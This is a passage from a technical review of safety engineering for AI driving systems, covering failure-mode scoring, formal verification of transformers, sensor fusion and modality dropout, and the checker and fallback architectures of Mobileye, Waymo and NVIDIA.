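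| Denoiser invents objects | Imaginary obstacles | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | Uncertainty estimates | 54 |
| Quantised U-Net loses features | Road edge missed in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Training that simulates quantisation | 50 |
| Planner ignores physical limits | 90-degree turn at highway speed | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Physics-based safety check | 50 |
| Text input misread | Wrong manoeuvre where traffic drives on the left | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | Learned check of path against command | 50 |
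| Training data corrupted | Systematic errors from bad labels or calibration | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | Data cleaning | 40 |

In the first row, low precision causes the denoiser to produce a pedestrian who does not exist. Severity is 9 because the car may make an emergency manoeuvre on a fast road. Occurrence is 7 because inputs unlike the training data often cause such errors, and detection is 4 because the false pedestrian looks plausible. Multiplying the scores gives 252.

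All the scores are expert judgement, and small disagreements can change the ranking. If another team rated both occurrence and detection one point lower, the result would be 9 × 6 × 3 = 162, and the failure would drop from joint first place to joint third. Multiplying the scores also ranks some of the most severe failures low. An impossible turn at highway speed has the maximum severity of 10, but its product of 150 puts it below an out-of-date dataset.

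### Checks around the model

As a remedy, *HySAFE-AI* adds three components around the driving model. A policy monitor estimates how reliable the planner's output is by checking whether the input resembles the training data and how uncertain the model is. A safety evaluator uses fixed rules and vehicle dynamics to reject unsafe trajectories. Plan arbitration then selects the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks.

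These components change the fault tree. A conventional tree would show the whole end-to-end model as one box, and a failure in that box could lead straight to an accident. Pitale and colleagues divide the box into failures of its parts, such as errors in the latent space and mispredicted motion. They then add the monitors, which turns a single-point failure into a dual-point or multi-point one, because an accident now requires the model to make an error and a monitor to miss it.

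The figures for the benefit are weak evidence. In every row, the severity and occurrence scores stay the same and only the detection score changes, dropping to 1. The first row's risk score falls to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 because the team judges that the monitor would almost certainly notice the phantom pedestrian. For some measures, detection is the wrong score to change. Better training, for example, should lower the occurrence score because it makes errors rarer, but it doesn't help detect the errors that remain.

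The monitors also differ in what they can catch. A physics check will reject a 90-degree turn at highway speed, but it will accept a smooth, straight path through a pedestrian whom the cameras missed, because the car can physically follow that path. The policy monitor may also miss the error if the model is confidently wrong. Catching it requires a second view of the road. Because the arbitration is a shared element, it keeps the full ASIL of the safety goal. If every trajectory fails the checks, the arbitration has nothing to select, and the car needs another way to stop safely. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the checks need computing time and may slow the car's reaction.

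### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification would provide stronger evidence than test scores because it proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, which may contain more images than anyone could test. The property is usually robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

The verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, then calculates bounds for the result of every operation, layer by layer, without running all those images. The proof is complete if the right answer scores above all the others even in the worst case that the final bounds allow. Because the bounds must include every possible value, they are usually wider than necessary, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Eventually they may allow a wrong answer that no real input would produce, which is a false alarm.

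Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Take one entry of each, q and k, and let both vary between −1 and 1. Their product also stays between −1 and 1. A common method places a flat plane above it:

qk ≤ q − k + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, but the bound is 3. The mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is exact there but just as loose at the opposite corner. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) choose between the two planes or blend them for each product. They tested text models with one to six layers and allowed one word of a sentence to change. On the six-layer models, they could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

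*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of queries and keys, rather than the softmax, makes the exact worst case of attention hard to compute. When the query can vary, finding that worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An efficient exact method exists when the query is fixed. The paper's bounds for GPT-2 are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than standard ones, but they cover one head at a time, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads.

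The annual verification competition shows how large a network current tools can handle. It grew from 8 teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to 11 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 report describes a task with two vision transformers, which have two and three layers, with three attention heads. They sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes with about 60% accuracy. One divides each image into 4 patches and the other into 16. The designers deliberately kept them small and replaced an operation that is hard to verify. The property to be verified allows each colour value to change by one step in 255, which nobody would notice.

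The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of the 200 cases, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. The designers had removed the easy cases beforehand. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks. This task may not expose false proofs, because the designers had also removed most cases with a known counterexample.

Researchers have analysed larger transformers by proving narrower properties or accepting weaker guarantees. Zhang and colleagues studied properties of the attention pattern, such as which word receives the most weight, in versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On the larger version they certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks suggested that the property might hold in up to 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Their results that span several layers rely on a sampled estimate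 of the error with a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. Ladner and Althoff analysed GPT-2 layer by layer because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

Other guarantees treat the model as a black box and are easier to obtain for full-size models. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability by running the model many times with random noise. Another kind of certificate covers attacks that alter one square patch of an image, much as a spot of dirt on a lens would. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports results for an earlier defence, PatchGuard, on a standard vision transformer that distinguishes 1,000 classes. With a patch 32 pixels wide, the guarantee typically covered the model's first choice. With an 80-pixel patch,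 it typically guaranteed only that the right answer was among the 1,000 classes.

The model in the Nvidia study has about 24 times as many parameters as the larger GPT-2. Size is not the only difficulty, because all these proofs concern small changes around one known input. Proving that a car will detect every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of all the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has written one.

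### What a network without attention would change

The competition also included networks without attention, some of them far larger. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties covered changes to only a single pixel. On a simplified object detector, it proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still mark the object after a small disturbance.

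A network without transformers would therefore be easier to verify, and faults would spread through it more slowly. But the manufacturer would still have no code to trace requirements to and no useful measure of structural coverage. Verification might also show that the network is not robust. In a task with small traffic-sign networks without attention, the verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

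Using a convolutional network instead of a transformer would improve explanations only a little. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested how well explanations of four convolutional networks and a vision transformer withstand small changes to the image. Methods based on the network's internal activations did worse on the transformer, and methods based on gradients were weak on both. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did well on both without needing access to the network's internals.

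### Testing and monitoring in place of inspection

A broader reply to these objections, consistent with the success of RISE, is that engineers can judge a network by its behaviour. A safety case must show that the risk is acceptably low, and a readable design is only one way to do so. ISO 26262 already accepts statistical evidence for random hardware failures. If a transformer performs well enough in enough representative tests, and an independent monitor catches the remaining errors, it may not matter that nobody can interpret the transformer's weights.

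The main weakness of this reply is the amount of testing it requires. If a car drives for T hours without a certain failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure's true rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the hardware target for ASIL D, would take 300 million hours without a failure. Waymo's robotaxis have covered more than 200 million miles, or about 8 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. If a certain failure never happened in that time, the record would support a rate below one in 2.7 million hours. The record would also have to apply to the current software. Engineers cannot trace which behaviours an update to the weights has changed, so they cannot simply carry the old evidence over.

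A monitor reduces how much engineers have to prove about the network, and several companies already put such checks in their cars. If the monitor is simple, engineers can trace its requirements and cover its code with tests in the usual way, and they may even be able to verify it formally. One competition task uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three verification tools settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of about two minutes per property. But these networks receive only five numbers describing the aircraft's state. In a car, another component would first have to extract such numbers from camera, LiDAR or radar data. If the monitor takes them from the transformer it checks, any pedestrian the transformer misses will also be missing from the monitor's data.

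## The case for building redundancy into one model

The conventional way to make a car's perception redundant is to build a second system. In January 2026, Kirchner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed instead using a single model with a separate encoder for each type of sensor. If the camera fails, the same network continues operating with data from the other sensors.

### The Munich proposal

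Each modality i has an encoder Eᵢ, which turns raw data from the input space Xᵢ into vectors in the shared latent space Z:

Eᵢ: Xᵢ → Z

The inputs might be camera images, LiDAR point clouds, or depth maps that another network has estimated from images. Attention then merges the vectors within Z into one description of the scene. For each task j, a decoder Dⱼ turns this description into an output in the space Yⱼ:

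Dⱼ: Z → Yⱼ

One decoder might draw 3D boxes around objects, while another labels every part of the image and a third produces driving commands. Kirchner and colleagues call the decoders modality-agnostic because they take vectors from Z regardless of which sensor the vectors came from. The box decoder should therefore work for the pedestrian at the kerb with or without the camera's contribution.

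In 2024 Ivanovic had already described the same sequence of encoders, shared latent space, transformer and task-specific decoders as a general pattern for driving foundation models. Kirchner and colleagues add a safety interpretation and claim two benefits. The first, "intrinsic redundancy", means that if a sensor fails or degrades, the other encoders still supply meaningful features, and the car keeps driving with lower but acceptable performance. The second, "informational enrichment", means that when all the sensors work, each contributes information that the others lack, which reduces uncertainty from both noisy data and gaps in what the model has learned.

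The link to ISO 26262 is an analogy in which encoders stand in for redundant subsystems and attention stands in for the voter by providing what Kirchner and colleagues call "implicit runtime arbitration". They also argue that the separation between encoders parallels the standard's requirement that redundant subsystems have no common cause of failure. They cite work from 2014 in which software checked the independence of redundant subsystems at runtime, but they do not describe such a check for encoders.

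The analogy with decomposition is loose because an encoder cannot meet a safety requirement alone. It produces only vectors, which the fusion network and a decoder must process before the car can brake for a pedestrian. An encoder is therefore the first part of a channel, and all the channels share the rest.

This concept paper reports no experiments, but it sketches an implementation. Software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera's image plane, fills the gaps to make a dense depth map, and aligns the map with the camera image. A vision transformer turns the result into tokens, and a larger transformer processes them together with text, such as a driver's request for a route. Existing vision-language models could then take in LiDAR data without a change of architecture, but the LiDAR would also depend on the camera's calibration and encoder. Kirchner and colleagues leave to future work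 how to verify that the encoders' representations are independent, monitor the fusion, validate fail-operational behaviour in real failures, and run the model efficiently on a car's computer. A safety case would need nearly all of this work before it could count the encoders as redundant.

### What the remaining sensors must supply

Intrinsic redundancy depends on a condition. The remaining modalities must contain "sufficient task-relevant mutual information". Mutual information measures how far one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If Y is what the task requires and X is the data from the remaining sensors, it is:

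I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before the car has any data, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once it has the data X. Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green, which is an uncertainty of one bit. A working camera removes nearly all of it. LiDAR and radar do not detect the light's colour, so they remove almost none, except through indirect hints such as whether other cars are stopping. However, LiDAR alone removes most of the uncertainty about a pedestrian's position. If the cameras fail, the condition can therefore still hold for locating pedestrians but not for reading traffic lights. Kirchner and colleagues give no threshold for "sufficient".

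A better network cannot recover information about the scene that its input lacks, but other inputs can supply some of it. Waymo uses its detailed maps as an input alongside the sensors and finds them especially helpful in poor visibility. A map can show where a traffic light hangs, though not its current colour.

Memory is another source of redundancy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, describes two ways to use it. The software can shift the previous bird's-eye-view grid by the distance the car has moved and combine it with the current one, or it can apply attention to several recent grids to track moving objects. But stored grids go out of date quickly. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres every second, and a pedestrian who was waiting a second ago may now be in the road.

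### Ways to combine features

Even if the remaining data contain enough information, the network still has to be able to use them. That depends partly on how it merges the features.

Concatenation, the method *BEVFusion* uses, places the feature vectors end to end. If the camera and LiDAR each supply 256 numbers for a grid cell, the combined vector has 512, and later layers learn which to use. No information is lost at this step, but the later layers always need 512 numbers as input. If the LiDAR fails, the software must fill its half with placeholders, usually zeros. The detector then receives features very different from those it gets when both sensors work, according to *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector designed to run on camera data, LiDAR data or both.

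Averaging needs no placeholders. The network adds the vectors entry by entry and divides by the number of available sensors, so the result always has 256 numbers. However, features from a poor sensor dilute those from a good one. Averaging also makes sense only if each entry has a similar meaning for every sensor, and giving two encoders the same output size does not ensure this. Wang and colleagues encourage it by using the same 200 × 200 queries, one for each place on the ground, to build one grid from the images and another from the LiDAR data.

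They also tried a weighted average. For each of the 256 entries, the model learns one number for the camera and one for the LiDAR, and a softmax turns the pair into weights that add up to 1. If only one sensor is available, it gets the full weight. After training, the LiDAR weights totalled 149.9 and the camera weights 106.1, so the model relied more on LiDAR overall, though not for every entry. The weights stay fixed after training, so they are the same in fog as in sunshine.

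These three methods performed similarly in the *UniBEV* tests. Averaged over runs with both sensors, with LiDAR alone and with cameras alone, concatenation reached 51.9% mAP, plain averaging 52.3% and weighted averaging 52.5%. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) handles a lost sensor more simply, by passing on the remaining sensor's features without fusing them.

Cross-attention lets the weights change with the scene. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) shrinks each sensor's grid to 4,096 tokens. The LiDAR tokens supply the queries and the camera tokens the keys and values, so each LiDAR token can draw on image features from anywhere on the grid. This suits data that line up only roughly, where stacking or adding would pair features from different places. Mounting the sensors in different places on the car can also cause misalignment. *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD* (Mustajbasic,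 2026) shows an example in which a LiDAR beam passes over a pedestrian whom the camera captures.

After the attention step, *FastBEVFusion* adds the original LiDAR features back to the result, so they still get through if the camera fails. If the LiDAR fails, however, the attention step has no meaningful queries.

*Cross Modal Transformer* (2023) treats the sensors more equally and is closer to the Munich design. It puts image tokens and LiDAR tokens into one list and encodes 3D coordinates into both. Object queries, which start from learned positions in the scene, then gather information from the whole list. If a sensor drops out, the list gets shorter, and attention can handle a list of any length.

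This model still runs when the LiDAR is missing, but its output may be poor. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) points out that the model then has difficulty extracting geometry from the images.

### Training with sensors missing

LiDAR measures distance directly, so a model that always has LiDAR data during training can learn to place most objects correctly without learning to judge depth from images. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) calls this tendency to rely on the stronger sensor and neglect the weaker one "modality dominance".

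Modality dropout is the usual remedy. During training, the software randomly withholds one modality so that the model has to manage with the other. Wang and colleagues control it with two probabilities. Let p be the chance of withholding a sensor at a given training step, and q the chance that, in such a step, the LiDAR is the one that stays:

- Both sensors: 1 − p
- LiDAR only: p × q
- Cameras only: p × (1 − q)

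With p and q both at 0.5, half the steps use both sensors, a quarter use only LiDAR and a quarter use only cameras.

Wang and colleagues then varied how often the model trained on each sensor alone. With only cameras available, the model reached 3.0% mAP if it had never trained on cameras alone, and 33.2% if one training step in eight had used only cameras. LiDAR performance depended less on this training. A model that had never trained on LiDAR alone still reached 45.5% with it, compared with 58.2% under the balanced scheme. A separate camera encoder therefore provides almost no redundancy unless the whole model is also trained to work with cameras alone.

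Developers use different amounts of dropout. *MambaFusion* (2026) sets the dropout probability at 0.15. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* uses the same 50/25/25 split as *UniBEV*, but first trains the camera path without any LiDAR. A second phase freezes the encoders and trains the part that weighs and merges the two paths, and a third trains everything together. This method withholds the raw data, whereas *UniBEV* withholds features after the encoders.

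Dropout prepares a model for a sensor that delivers nothing. A dirty lens or a misaligned LiDAR still delivers data, some of it wrong. Fusion can then do worse than a single good sensor, according to *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), a summary of research on robot perception. Its remedy is a model that estimates how reliable the image features are and reduces their weight accordingly. Mustajbasic instead degrades the signals during training, so that attention gives more weight to the healthier sensors. On the road, either method has to cope with kinds of damage missing from the training data.

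### Why merge before deciding

The strongest argument for fusing features early is that weak evidence from several sensors can add up. In a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *Waymo* (2025), Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke describes fusion as updating a belief, with each piece of evidence changing the estimated probability of what is on the road.

Suppose that, before the car looks, the chance of a pedestrian at a certain spot is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. It is raining, and each sensor returns only a faint signal. The camera's signal is 5 times as likely if a pedestrian is there as if nobody is, the LiDAR's 8 times and the radar's 4 times. If the sensors err independently, the odds multiply:

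1/99 × 5 × 8 × 4 ≈ 1.6

Together, the three sensors give a probability of about 62% that a pedestrian is present, while any one sensor alone would give between 4% and 8%. If three separate channels each report a pedestrian only above 50%, none of them reports one, and a voter has no detections to combine. A model that merges the sensors' features before applying a threshold can still detect the pedestrian.

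Separate channels could recover some of this gain by passing on their faint detections with probabilities attached, but the system would then have to filter out many false detections. Mustajbasic gives the example of RadarNet, a detector that merges finished LiDAR and radar detections and needs extensive processing afterwards to suppress false alarms.

Vanhoucke adds that more information from different sources provably improves the estimate, even if that information is noisy. The proof holds only if the model correctly represents how noisy each source is and how their errors are related. If spray from a lorry disturbs the camera and the LiDAR together, multiplying by 5 and then by 8 counts some of the evidence twice. If a lens is dirty and the model still treats the image as clean, the factor of 5 is wrong, and adding the camera may make the estimate worse. A neural network does not carry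 out this multiplication explicitly, though training may lead it to do something similar in conditions that are well represented in the data.

Scale is another argument for a single model. Waymo reports that a few large models make better use of big datasets and computing power than many specialised ones, and that they improve with size, as language models have. With fusion, the model learns from data which features matter, whereas older software relied on engineers' assumptions. A single model can also learn from all the data, whereas three channels that train on separate datasets, as in BMW's example, have to divide it. Training can adjust every encoder in the single model to suit the final output.

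### Fused models in industry

Waymo's robotaxis, which use a single fusion encoder, are the most prominent example of redundancy within one model. According to StationLM's transcript, Vanhoucke said that engineers can hide one camera and the system will be "okay with that", and that it still understands the scene when one camera is dirty. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company found, when training its models, that visibility was far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed.

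These are Waymo's own statements, and it gives no figures to support them. Hiding one camera is also a mild test, because the other cameras, the LiDAR and the radar keep working. Waymo also uses an independent validation layer, which checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls this layer "non-negotiable" for level 4. Its safety record therefore supports fusion combined with an outside check.

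The carmaker Rivian presented a similar design in December 2025. Its R2 vehicle is to have 11 cameras, five radars and a forward-facing LiDAR, on hardware planned for late 2026. According to Rivian, the network encodes every pixel, radar return and LiDAR return, projects them into a common geometric space and combines them there. Transformer decoders then identify surrounding objects and produce a map of occupied space, a local road map and possible trajectories. Rivian calls this early fusion, but by the usual definitions it is intermediate fusion, because the network encodes the sensor data before combining it.

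Rivian emphasises that the network learns how to combine the sensors, so no handwritten rules settle disagreements between them. It also claims that several sensor types can match the accuracy of a single type with much less training data. Rivian's head of electrical hardware, Vidya Rajagopalan, called the camera the "main workhorse" and described radar and LiDAR as critical for rare cases (Fortune, 2025).

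Rivian's example is weaker evidence for fail-operational design than Waymo's. The hands-free feature Rivian announced at the event still needs a driver to watch the road, and the company planned eyes-off driving for later. The car's single LiDAR also covers only the area ahead, so only cameras and radar can back each other up at the sides and rear.

### How attention differs from a voter

When Waymo's sensors disagree, Vanhoucke said, "It's not like they're voting", because the system merges their information.

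A simplified example has one query and two tokens, with scaled attention scores of 1 for the camera and 2 for the LiDAR. The softmax gives the camera a weight of e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 and the LiDAR 0.73. Each token's value is its estimate of the distance to an obstacle, 22 metres for the camera and 20 for the LiDAR. In a real network, the distance would be spread over many numbers. The table shows the effect of different LiDAR failures.

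| LiDAR token | Camera weight | LiDAR weight | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 20 m | 0.27 | 0.73 | 21 m |
| Masked | 1 | 0 | 22 m |
| Replaced by zeros | 0.73 | 0.27 | 16 m |
| Corrupted to 60 m, same score | 0.27 | 0.73 | 50 m |

Masking the dead sensor gives the camera all the weight, which is what redundancy is meant to achieve. If the sensor's token is instead set to zeros and the layer adds no constant terms, its key is also all zeros and its score is 0. Because e⁰ is 1, the dead sensor still gets 0.27 of the weight, and its value of zero makes the obstacle seem closer than it is. Training with zeros can teach later layers to correct for this, which is one reason modality dropout helps.

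The corrupted token is the most dangerous case. A faulty LiDAR can produce a token with a wrong value but a key that looks normal. The token therefore gets a normal score, keeps its weight of 0.73, and makes an obstacle 20 metres away appear to be 50 metres away.

With only two sensors, a voter could detect the disagreement but not identify which sensor was wrong. If a third sensor, a radar, measures 21 metres and has an attention score of 1, the weights become 0.21 for the camera, 0.58 for the LiDAR and 0.21 for the radar, and the combined distance is 44 metres. A voter that takes the middle value would select 22 metres, even if the LiDAR reported 600, whereas the attention result would grow with the LiDAR's error.

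A voter compares complete answers under a fixed rule that engineers can test. If no two answers agree, it can trigger a safe stop. Attention weights always add up to 1, so an attention layer blends its inputs even when all of them are bad. Across several layers, a transformer might learn to compare the sensors and give less weight to one that disagrees with the others, but the architecture does not guarantee this. To exclude a failed sensor with certainty, another component has to detect the failure and mask that sensor's input.

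## The case for separate channels and an outside arbiter

An attention layer may learn to ignore a faulty sensor, but engineers cannot prove that it always will. One response is to move part of the safety-critical decision from the learned model to a component that engineers can specify and test separately. Three companies have published designs of this kind. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, builds separate perception systems and a rule for choosing between them. Waymo checks the output of a single fused model. NVIDIA runs a conventional driving system alongside a learned one.

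### A complex actor and a simpler checker

All three designs draw on a pattern older than self-driving cars, which engineers call doer/checker, monitor/actuator or commander-monitor. One component decides what to do, and another tests those decisions against rules and blocks any that fail.

Suppose a neural network in a car travelling at 50 km/h plans to brake at 6 metres per second squared after one second. The car would cover 14 metres before braking and 16 metres while braking, for a total of 30 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead, a checker that calculates this distance rejects the plan. The calculation takes a few lines of code, however large the network is, but the checker must receive the pedestrian's position.

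Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner argued for using this pattern in cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). The actor can have a low ASIL if the checker has a high one and detects every dangerous fault in the actor. Developers can then put the complexity, including machine learning, into the actor and keep the checker small enough to develop with full rigour. Koopman and Wagner add that engineers need a way to find faults in the checker, because a broken checker may approve everything, and nobody will notice until the actor makes a mistake.

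Under ISO 26262, this split assigns ASIL D(D) to the checker and QM(D) to the actor. The basic pair is only fail-silent, meaning it stops producing output when the checker finds a fault. A car without an attentive driver therefore needs a second pair or a third component that can take over. *TTTech and Infineon reveal fail-operational electronic architecture* (Butcher, 2021) describes a design in which a "Fallback" computer replaces a failed "Doer" within milliseconds, and software of different ASILs shares the hardware.

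A quick takeover helps only if the fallback can take the car somewhere safe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup manoeuvres, states that the fallback path must stay within the set of safe states throughout and end in the set of minimal risk conditions. Both sets depend on which parts still work. For example, a car with weakened steering may be unable to reach the hard shoulder, so its only option may be to stop in its lane.

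### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues that most cars with several sensor types have complementary sensors rather than redundant ones, because each sensor supplies part of a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and LiDAR alone. Its production design combines the two subsystems, and each is supposed to build a complete model, except for the colour of traffic lights, which only cameras detect.

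Mobileye resolves conflicts between the two subsystems with a rule it calls primary-guardian-fallback (PGF). The primary and the fallback each compute an answer, such as the position of the lane. The guardian only checks whether the primary's answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer.

For a yes-or-no decision, PGF gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye uses the example of braking, with the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the LiDAR as fallback:

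| Camera (primary) | Radar (guardian) | LiDAR (fallback) | Primary valid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake | Either | Yes | Brake |
| Do not brake | Do not brake | Either | Yes | Do not brake |
| Brake | Do not brake | Brake | No | Brake |
| Brake | Do not brake | Do not brake | No | Do not brake |
| Do not brake | Brake | Brake | No | Brake |
| Do not brake | Brake | Do not brake | No | Do not brake |

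Three systems may give three different curves for the same lane, so a majority vote does not work. PGF avoids this problem because the guardian only has to accept or reject one of the curves.

The car follows a wrong answer only if two of the three systems fail together. Either the guardian accepts a bad primary answer, or it rejects the primary answer, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, gives the error probability as O(ε²) if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent. The formula therefore assumes that the fallback is as good as the primary. If the primary and guardian each fail once in 1,000 cases but a crude fallback fails once in 10, the car follows a wrong answer about once in 5,000 cases, only five times better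 than the primary alone.

Mobileye also expects separate subsystems to make validation easier. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) puts the failure rate that must be demonstrated at about one in 10 million to 100 million hours, more hours than any test fleet can drive before a car goes on sale. According to Mobileye, a car that fuses its sensor data before building a model of the surroundings would need hundreds of millions of hours of data after every software update. Separate subsystems would need only tens of thousands of hours each, but, as in BMW's example, this reduction depends on their errors being independent.

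Shashua also claims that Mobileye's car can keep driving when one subsystem fails, whereas a car with early fusion must stop at once. The claim about early fusion is too general, because modality dropout can train a fused model to continue without a sensor. After such a failure, Mobileye's car also has fewer independent views for checking its decisions.

### Mobileye's argument against training the sensors together

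Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue that a fused network may never learn to use all its sensors well. They call this the shortcut learning problem and illustrate it with a small mathematical model. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, and each of three sensors is wrong with probability ε:

x₁ = y·r₁, x₂ = y·r₂, x₃·x₄·x₅ = y·r₃

Each r is normally +1 and becomes −1 when that sensor errs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for radar and LiDAR, which show the answer directly. The camera is harder to learn from because its answer is the product of three numbers, two of them random, and no single one gives any information about the answer.

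A network trained on all five inputs soon learns to copy x₁ or x₂, which is wrong in only a fraction ε of cases. The camera can improve on this only when radar and LiDAR disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples, so almost all the training data provide no signal for learning the camera's pattern. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that the error stays at ε for a time of about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone. If ε is one in 1,000, that is about a thousand times as long as learning the camera alone. Three networks that train separately and then vote reach an error of O(ε²) without this delay.

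The example is artificial, but *UniBEV* found a similar effect in real data, where a fused detector that had never trained on cameras alone was almost useless when given only camera images. A small share of camera-only training improved it greatly, because this training, a form of modality dropout, supplies the examples that the network in Mobileye's model lacks. The argument is therefore strong against simply feeding all the sensors into one network, but weaker if the developers deliberately train that network on each modality.

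Mobileye uses transformers in its camera subsystem, which also has an output that goes straight from images to driving commands. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept this end-to-end output as a redundant component that may fail fairly often, but doubt that it could be reliable enough alone.

Mobileye plans to divide the subsystems between two circuit boards in Chauffeur, a system intended to let the driver look away. According to the company's annual report for 2025, the primary board has two chips for camera perception and mapping. The other board has one chip, which handles radar and LiDAR perception and also runs the fusion logic. If that second board fails, the car loses both its radar-LiDAR perception and its arbiter, so the primary board must be able to stop the car without them.

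Mobileye Drive, the company's driverless system, uses four chips on two computers. In Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, Mobileye's Dan Galves says that if one computer burns out, the car can still reach the side of the road or continue for a while in a limited mode. The annual report lists both Chauffeur and Drive as products for future deployment, so there is no large driverless record yet to test the PGF argument.

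### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo fuses its sensor data in one encoder and puts the independent component at the system's output. According to Waymo's August 2026 account, this validation layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed trajectory would exceed a physical limit, break a traffic law or risk a collision.

These checks need different amounts of information. To check whether the car can follow a curve, the layer needs only the planned path and speed and an estimate of the road's grip. At 50 km/h, a turn with a radius of 15 metres requires a sideways acceleration of about 13 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. To check for a red light, the layer needs the light's colour and the lane it controls. To check for a collision, it needs the positions of other road users and a prediction of where they will go.

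Waymo's layer differs from the classic pattern because it is itself based on AI. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Such a checker can probably judge complicated traffic better than a short list of rules can, but it brings back the difficulties with tracing requirements and measuring test coverage that a simple checker was meant to avoid. Waymo could reduce these difficulties by writing the physical limits as conventional code and using learned components only where judgement is needed, but it does not explain in its account how it divides the work.

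The account also does not specify where the layer gets its information about the road. If it relies on the fused model's own detections, it will miss whatever that model misses.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA sells chips and driving software to carmakers, and groups its safety products under the name Halos. Its driving software contains two complete systems, or stacks. One is a conventional modular stack, and the other is an end-to-end model that runs Alpamayo, which takes in images and language and produces driving actions. In NVIDIA's diagram of the design (2025), the control software receives either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

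In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the normal driving, and NVIDIA says the conventional stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. According to Stellar Moments' summary of chief executive Jensen Huang's January 2026 keynote, an evaluator continuously decides which stack should be in control, selecting Alpamayo when confidence is high and the conventional stack when it is low. The conventional stack took six to seven years to build and is, by the same account, fully traceable.

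The conventional stack in NVIDIA's design has its own perception, so it can in principle detect a pedestrian the end-to-end model missed. The design therefore offers more than a check on physical limits. Both stacks still depend on the car's sensors, so a dirty lens may affect both.

NVIDIA presents the end-to-end model as the one for complex and rare situations, but these are also where the model's confidence is most likely to be low. The conventional stack may therefore take over in the scenes that are hardest for it. The design makes sense if the conventional stack only has to slow down and stop, but less so if it has to keep driving through the scene.

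The road evidence so far comes from supervised driving. NVIDIA calls the CLA's system "Level 2++", an industry label for an advanced level 2 system. Supervised driving can show how often the two stacks disagree, but not whether the car would reach a safe stop without a driver.

### Which part carries the high ASIL

The companies publish little about the ASILs of their arbiters. The table sets out what they disclose.

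| Design | What proposes the action | What checks it | What takes over | Published ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Primary | Guardian, using separate perception | Fallback, a second driving system | None for the three PGF roles |
| Waymo | Planner fed by a fused encoder | AI-based validation layer | Backstop of unspecified form | None |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end model | Rule-based guardrails | Conventional stack | ASIL D for the operating system |

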